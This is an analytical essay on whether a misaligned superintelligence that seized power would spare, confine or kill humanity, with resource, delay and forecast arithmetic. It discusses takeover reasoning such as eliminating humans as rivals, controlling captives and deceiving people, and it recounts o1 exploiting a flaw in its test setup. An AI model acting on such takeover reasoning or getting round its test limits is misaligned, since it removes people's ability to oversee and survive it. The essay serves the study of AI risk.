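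Around 2000, the US government found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. After years of work, engineers found that the original process had depended on an impurity that the new process removed. The original workers hadn't known it mattered. Keeping them on would have helped because they could have repeated the old process, but a full record of the ingredients would have helped too. An AI that couldn't tell which details mattered could record far more of them than people usually do.

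A living population also loses information, because about 60 million people die each year and almost everyone alive today will be dead within a century unless someone cures ageing. Turchin recognises this and asks the AI to find a cure, because every death destroys something the AI might want later. If the AI left people alone, humanity would survive, but the people alive today would die and whatever they hadn't passed on would be lost. If it could make good enough brain scans, it would keep more of what people know now than their descendants would.

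Culture may be the hardest thing to restart from storage. Hebrew became an everyday language again around 1900, after people had used it mainly for prayer, study and writing for well over a thousand years, which shows how much a written record can preserve. But modern Hebrew differs from the ancient language, and the adults who taught it to the first children already spoke other languages and knew how to raise a family. If everyone were dead, machines would have to raise the first new generation without such adults.

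The OECD chapter makes a similar point about forests. People can sometimes replace an ancient forest with a new one that looks the same, but the new forest has a different ecology. Whether that matters depends on what they wanted the forest for. Children raised by machines might be enough if the AI needed human labor, but not if it needed something from an old, unbroken culture.

That possibility gives an AI a reason to keep communities in which parents raise their own children, as well as the embryos and records, but little reason to keep every member of every community.

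### How many people, and in what conditions?

The critic of the letter compared people to three-toed sloths. Conserving sloths doesn't require a billion of them, and the critic thought a few thousand people would be enough. They could live in an O'Neill cylinder, a large rotating space station with farmland inside. If they became troublesome, the AI could put sedatives in the air or turn off the life support. Ten thousand survivors would be about one in 800,000 of the people alive today.

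Such a station might work well as insurance against the AI's ignorance but would be poor insurance against disaster. People who depended on the AI's machines for air would die when the machines failed, just when the AI needed them. To be a useful backup, they would have to grow their own food and live in several widely separated places. They would probably be safest on a habitable planet, where they could breathe without equipment.

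The number of people needed would then depend on what they had to do. A few hundred in each place might be enough to open a vault and start the machines inside. Rebuilding the machines from nothing would take far more people, including skilled workers such as chip engineers, who Lee thinks could take decades to replace. To keep people who could do this, an AI would need to keep a large industrial society, so it would have a strong reason to stock the vaults instead.

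The essayist A. Nobody expects the AI to keep as few human caretakers as it can, because each one uses resources and makes the group harder to control. It would also keep them happy, since contented people are less likely to rebel and more likely to repair the system that looks after them. The essay describes a comfortable society whose members grow up knowing nothing else and can't imagine living without the AI.

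The AI could only take this so far. Changing people's genes to make them obedient might damage their ability to solve problems, and people who had never made a decision would be little help in a crisis. A disaster might also cut people off from the AI for long enough that they began to wonder whether they wanted it back. The writer A. Nobody thinks limits on having children would be the hardest part of the arrangement for people to accept. The AI might allow children as a reward for good service or by lottery, but those who missed out could become resentful.

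An AI that kept people only because it might discover a use for them would have less reason to keep them happy. One commenter worried that the letter's arguments could save people from extinction but leave them with lives not worth living. Chakrabarti tries to prevent this by asking the AI not to enslave people or make them suffer more than they do now. But the argument from ignorance gives the AI no reason to agree, unless it thinks miserable or captive people would be less useful later.

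## If people can be replaced, does it follow that they would be killed?

If an AI concluded that people were no use to it as workers, research subjects, evidence of its good conduct or a reserve, it would have no practical reason to protect them, but it would still need a reason to remove them. In the decision rule, H (what people produce with their resources) and L (their irreplaceable goods) would both be zero, so an indifferent AI would remove people only if S, the value of those resources to other users, was greater than K, what the AI would give up to take them. That depends partly on how much the resources are worth to an AI that has the rest of the universe to use.

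### Bodies, land and sunlight

People's bodies contain very little material, although Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms makes it sound as if a superintelligence would want them in particular. Eight billion people averaging 50 kilograms have a mass of 400 million tonnes, about 7 parts in 100 trillion of the Earth's. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, 450 billion of it in plants, a figure that *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* also uses. They took carbon to be 15 percent of an animal's living weight, as *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size* explains. At that rate, people contain about 60 million tonnes of carbon, one part in 9,000 of the total for all living things. People, livestock and other large land mammals together contain about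 170 million tonnes, according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*.

Bodies are also poor fuel. Burning every human body would release less energy than the Earth receives from the Sun in a minute.

What people need in order to live is a much larger share of what the AI could use, though still a small one.

| What the AI would leave for people | Amount | Share |
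|---|---|---|
| The matter in their bodies | 400 million tonnes | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Earth's mass |
| The energy their bodies run on | 800 billion watts | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| Life in shelters, at 10 kilowatts each | 80 trillion watts | 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 174,000 trillion watts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |

The 800 billion watts come from MIRI's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where Yudkowsky allows 100 watts per person. The 10 kilowatts are an invented allowance, about four times the average person's total energy use today. Earth's share of sunlight is (R/2d)², where R is the Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, 150 million kilometres.

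Leaving the Earth its sunlight takes about 2,000 times as much energy as keeping everyone in shelters. So an AI with some reason to keep people alive might still destroy the planet they live on.

An AI with no reason to keep people alive could kill them without wanting anything from them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that if the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, the biosphere freezes. It has good reason to do that, since the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, as *on eating the sun* notes. Christiano finds it more plausible that the by-products of rapid industry would wreck the climate first.

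Waste heat alone could be enough to kill people. Human industry uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Suppose an AI's industry on Earth got its power from nuclear fusion or space and doubled its energy use every year, roughly the rate Binder thinks an automated economy could manage. Its waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight in under 13 years and warm the planet by about 50°C. About three years earlier, a tenth as much heat would already warm it by 6 or 7°C.

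Whether an agent's weak preference for leaving people intact would save them depends on how much habitat they need. The model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which an agent burns the cells of a region it doesn't care about, can illustrate this. Suppose the region has 1,000 cells, people occupy ten of them, and every cell the agent burns adds one point to its score elsewhere. An indifferent agent burns all 1,000. If the agent also gets 50 points for leaving people intact, and people can survive on their ten cells, it burns only the other 990. But if people need 100 cells to survive, the agent would give up 100 points to gain 50, so it burns everything.

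### What would a delay cost?

For an AI with plans beyond the solar system, the main drawback of sparing people is probably delay. It would have to hold back its industry while it built shelters or found cleaner methods. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow it by "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's notes, expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, so he thinks keeping people alive would use well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources.

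He doesn't show how he gets from a month to a billionth, but we can check it using the expansion of the universe. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) explains that the expansion is speeding up and will eventually separate every group of galaxies from all the others. Most of the matter that a civilisation could now colonise will then be out of its reach. Much of what astronomers can see is already too far away. *A Map of the Universe* calculates that nothing launched today could catch a galaxy with a redshift above 1.69 (redshift measures how much expansion has stretched a galaxy's light). Galaxies at that redshift are now about 16 billion light years away, which is the farthest the AI could reach.

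On a map that expands along with the universe, this limit moves one light year closer every year. The volume inside it depends on the cube of its radius, so the share that the AI loses in a year is about

3 × 1/16,000,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

A month's delay loses a twelfth of that, or about one part in 60 billion. Slower probes can reach less, but each year of delay loses roughly the same share of what they can reach. Greenblatt's billionth corresponds to a delay of about five years, so his upper limit is generous.

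The same loss looks enormous in absolute terms. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. If the AI's probes could reach that many, a month's delay would lose it about 30 billion stars. Leaving people the whole Sun would mean giving up only one star, unless doing without the Sun delayed the first launches.

Soares uses this kind of reasoning to explain why an AI would burn the biosphere for energy. Doing so could speed up the AI's thinking or its probes, letting it reach galaxies that it would otherwise miss. The chemical energy in all living things is less than the Sun gives off in a ten-thousandth of a second, but the AI could use it before it had built its solar collectors. If that brought the launch of its probes forward by a day, the AI would gain about a billion stars. Christiano calls this gain a rounding error compared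 with the month or so that the AI would lose by keeping the Earth livable. The gain is indeed a tiny share of the total, but an indifferent AI would still have no reason to give it up.

Some AIs might not want distant galaxies. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* observes that a civilisation that values only places it can stay in contact with would gain little by expanding beyond the largest cluster that gravity holds together. If such an AI waited a month, it would lose a month of starlight but no stars. The Sun has about five billion years of fuel left, so a month is about one part in 60 billion of that.

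### People as a threat

Soares gives another reason an indifferent AI would kill people. A species that has just built one superintelligence might build another, and the new one could be a serious rival. He thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to monitor them well enough to stop every secret project.

Under the decision rule, a threat makes H negative. If sparing people left even a one-in-a-million chance that the AI would lose everything, its expected loss would be about 60,000 times what it would lose from a month's delay. Safety could therefore matter far more to the AI than anything it could build from people's resources.

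Shulman replied that policing people would require very little. An AI society would already have capable machines everywhere, and it could assign several superintelligent guards to each person without using much more energy than the people themselves. His point holds even if the guards use far more energy than that. Ten one-kilowatt guards for every person would need 80 trillion watts in total, about 2 parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output. Christiano likewise thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans much lower than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

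Controlling people wouldn't require preventing every crime. People would need advanced chips to build a rival superintelligence, and the AI could take these away. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that destroying human technology would be easier than destroying humans, because eight billion people without technology couldn't produce a rival any time soon. But the commenter admitted that most people depend on global supply chains and might not survive without them.

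Shulman's argument is convincing for an AI that has fully secured its power, but less so for one that has only just taken over, has few robots and could still lose. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI is likely to kill a larger share of people, because it would have more trouble ensuring victory any other way. Killing most people might also help it keep power afterwards. But he adds that an AI might need human allies for a while, and could lose them by killing on a large scale.

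### How much would the AI have to care?

So far the AI has been completely indifferent. Now let V be the terminal value that it places on the people alive today, measured in the same units as everything else. The AI removes people only if

S − H > K + L + V

If K and L are zero, and people produce nothing and threaten nobody, V only has to exceed what the superintelligence gives up by sparing them. The table expresses that loss in two ways, using the estimate of 2 × 10²¹ stars.

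| What the AI does for people | Share of its future resources | Stars given up per person |
|---|---|---|
| Runs them as uploads (Greenblatt's rough figure) | 10⁻¹² | 0.25 |
| Accepts a month's delay | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 |
| Accepts a year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 50 |
| Keeps the Earth intact (Greenblatt's upper limit) | 10⁻⁹ | 250 |

Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people, and thinks a preference for sparing them strong enough to outweigh that gain would be common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, being kind to fictional characters and honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, a billionth is one cent every 200 years. An AI's preferences would probably form in a messy way, and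 Christiano knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that rules out a slight concern for the civilisation that made it.

The same preference looks much stronger in the last column. A paperclip maximiser with some fondness for people would accept a month's delay only if it valued each person more than all the paperclips it could make from four stars.

A reader of Redwood Research's notes gave the example of an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing eight billion people, because together they are worth more to it than the solar system. But they are worth only as much as eight million stars, and delay would lose the AI nearly 400 billion stars a year, so sparing them would justify a delay of only about 11 minutes.

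Another reader compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the grocery money on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, and still never choose to give up a galaxy for them. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, and he agreed that a weak preference like the shopper's for apples wouldn't be enough.

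The dispute is therefore about how the AI's preferences combine. An AI that set aside a fixed share of its wealth for each thing it cared about could easily keep people alive. One that added up value across the universe would compare the value of people with the value it could get from stars, and people would usually be worth less. Humans do some of both. Most would refuse to kill a planet of harmless aliens to gain a galaxy, even if they could do a lot of good with it, but this looks more like following a rule against killing than calculating that the aliens are worth more.

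### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky wrote his essay about the Sun to answer people who think a superintelligence will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth receives 4.54 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and he compares this to the same share of the $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which is $77.18. Arnault's wealth doesn't mean that he will send $77 to anyone who asks. He can easily afford to, but whether he spends the money depends mostly on whether he wants what it would buy.

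This is a good reply to anyone who relies on size alone. It sets V at zero, and any positive gain outweighs zero. It doesn't answer Christiano, who claims that V probably isn't zero.

Readers commenting on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* also pointed out that Arnault does give money away, which complicates the comparison. One reader put the total at around $100 million, or less than 0.1 percent of his wealth. Others defended Yudkowsky by noting that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that humanity would be one possible cause among a vast number. Another reader replied that people would only be asking to keep something they already had, not to receive a gift. Many humans would care about that difference because they think taking is worse than not giving, but an AI that cares only about how matter ends up would not.

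The strongest objection to relying on an AI's slight caring came from one commenter, who argued that the amount of caring needed depends on what else is going on, and rises when people most need protection. Suppose the AI would pay a dollar to keep someone alive. While the Earth is intact, air and warmth are free, so the dollar may be enough. Once the AI's economy starts taking the planet apart, the same person needs a sealed habitat with its own air and food, which costs more than the AI will pay.

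The AI might not want to take the planet apart. Yudkowsky discusses the hope that superintelligences might stop at a few gigawatts each, but he expects companies to keep training AIs to be more persistent, because persistence helps solve hard problems and solving hard problems is profitable. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. During a test of its hacking skills, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the testing system, started the computer itself and got the answer from it. This shows persistence at a task, but not a desire for unlimited resources. Greenblatt notes, however, that if several AIs held power and just one wanted to expand quickly, it would do so unless the others agreed to prevent it or fought.

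### Impatience and competition

The loss from a month's delay is tiny only if the AI is extraordinarily patient. Suppose instead that it values things 5 percent less for each year it has to wait for them, as an investor might. A month's delay would then lose it about 0.4 percent of everything it valued, some 250 million times as much as the lost galaxies. It would also care little about galaxies that its probes wouldn't reach for billions of years, and much more about nearby land and sunlight.

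Greenblatt accepts that an AI's slight caring might not save people if a month's delay lost the AI more than about a millionth of what it valued. It would lose that much at any discount rate above roughly 0.0012 percent a year, which is very low by human standards. He replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they have less to gain from a long campaign for power and are more likely to accept a deal now. That makes this danger less likely, but an AI could be too impatient to delay a month to spare people and still patient enough to plan a takeover that took a few years.

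Competition has a similar effect. Suppose two equal AIs have industries that double every year, and one pauses for a month to build shelters. If they divide the universe in proportion to the size of their industries, the share of the AI that paused falls from 50 percent to about 48.6 percent. That loss is about 900 million times what an AI with no rival would lose by pausing. If their industries doubled every month, its share would fall to a third. The problem arises only if the AIs can't make or enforce an agreement to pause together.

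Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on extremely small priorities, even ones that need few resources, because arranging anything takes effort and attention. An AI might similarly have a mild preference for people to live but never act on that preference. He thinks this is unlikely for an AI that is already organising industry across a whole planet.

### Would it keep people, or make something it liked better?

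Even an AI that cared enough might not care about the people who exist, and might replace them with what Soares calls an "optimized" imitation. The substitution objection therefore also applies to things the AI values for their own sake. If the AI likes conversation, happiness or human faces, living people are only one way to produce them, and probably not the best.

The effect on V can be large. Suppose an AI gets 10 units of value from a world of ordinary people and 1,000 from a world of imitations that uses the same resources. The AI cares a great deal about human-like things, and that gives it a reason to get rid of the originals. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI that prefers more happy humans to fewer, other things being equal, but mainly wants to run one particular computation that human brains perform. If nothing constrained it, this AI would fill the world with chips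 that imitated that part of a brain.

But some ways of caring don't allow substitution. Parents don't usually want to exchange their child for a better one, because they love that particular child. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that AIs trained on human culture might learn a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. This would give an AI a reason to leave existing humans alone, though not to create humans if there weren't any. Replacing people with imitations wouldn't satisfy that respect, because the AI would have to violate someone's boundaries to make room for them.

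Respect of this kind would be a terminal value with no substitute. It would also avoid the comparison with stars if the AI treated it as a limit on its actions rather than one more thing to add up. But nobody has shown that training would produce it or that it would last as the AI became more capable. Soares argues that language models learn what people value along with many close approximations, such as what people think they want, and that a superintelligence pursuing one of these could still produce a terrible world.

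An AI's interest in people could also be worse for them than indifference. One commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objected to discussions of slightly caring AIs that barely mention fates worse than death. An AI that wanted people around, but not in a way they would want, might never let them die.

Uploads fall between survival and imitation. An AI that scanned someone's brain and ran a faithful copy might count that as sparing the person, and for most of the AI's purposes it would be right, but many people would call it murder. An AI that respected their wishes would have to ask first and give those who refused a place to live. On the figures above, that would take about 16 times as much as uploading everybody, if building the shelters delayed the AI by a month.

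### How many people would die?

Greenblatt has published the most detailed forecast. He estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, humans would have about a 25 percent chance of going extinct, and about 50 percent of living people would die on average. The second figure averages over scenarios in which everyone dies and scenarios in which few do, so it isn't a prediction that half of humanity would die.

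His forecast depends on his definitions. He counts a takeover only if AIs seize effectively all power and don't get it through deals with people that the AIs largely honour. Extinction means that every human in this universe dies within 300 years as a result of the takeover. Death includes being changed into a very different person without informed consent. He counts willing uploads as alive, so his forecast would be gloomier if uploading always counted as death.

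He adds up three causes.

| Cause | Chance of very many deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | not given (about 25% of people die on average) | 5% |

The figures in the last row apply if industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. Adding the last column gives 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds about another 25 percentage points to the average.

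Greenblatt accepts the central claim of the substitution objection's defenders. He thinks that if AIs had all the power, didn't care about people and had no outside incentive to keep them alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry. His estimate of the risk from industrial expansion is low because he gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people, either because they care or because aliens or simulators might reward them for it. He gives a 20 percent chance that such a motive would fail, for instance through impatience or competition, so the chance that a small motive exists and is enough is about 70 percent. The possibility of stronger motives, or of AIs that don't want to expand quickly, slightly improves people's odds of survival.

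The conclusion then depends on the 85 percent chance that a superintelligence would care about people even slightly. The reader who proposed the example with 1,000 units per star put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and neither estimate is based on measurement. With 15 percent instead of 85, and nothing else changed, a small motive would save people in only 12 percent of cases.

In 2023, Christiano also thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. He thought AIs might be completely indifferent to people and kill them for resources, but he considered deaths from conflict, a weak AI's struggle for power, or an AI's unusual preferences more likely. Another commenter in the same thread first put the chance that AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, then lowered it to about 20 percent. A change that large suggests that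 even people who have thought hard about these forecasts have little to base them on.

John Clark Levin's forecast implies a much higher figure, with about 89 percent of people dying on average after a takeover. He gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence leads to extinction or leaves only a tiny fraction of humanity in zoo-like captivity, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. His 29 percent isn't comparable with Greenblatt's 25 percent because it covers all futures, not only those with a takeover. If the takeovers are the 37 percent of cases in which more than 1 percent of people die, about 78 percent of them lead to extinction or near-extinction.

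Levin thinks that partial outcomes are unlikely. People would fight an AI whose factories were boiling the oceans, and the AI would either lose or have a strong reason to wipe them out. Societies also tend to absorb damage until hospitals, power grids and armies fail, after which deaths rise steeply. He compares this to plane crashes, which usually kill either nobody or everybody. He adds that today's AIs often misbehave in irrational ways, so a future one might not work out how little it would take to spare people.

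The resource figures assume that people do nothing while the AI decides, and his point about resistance corrects this. But it applies mainly to a slow or incomplete takeover. An AI with overwhelming power could move people into shelters whether they resisted or not, and one that had gained power by deceiving people might meet no resistance until it was too late to matter. The comparison with planes is weaker, because people on a plane all hit the ground together, while people on Earth live in very different places. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and the rest survived. A superintelligence could design a plague that killed a far larger share, but only if it wanted to.
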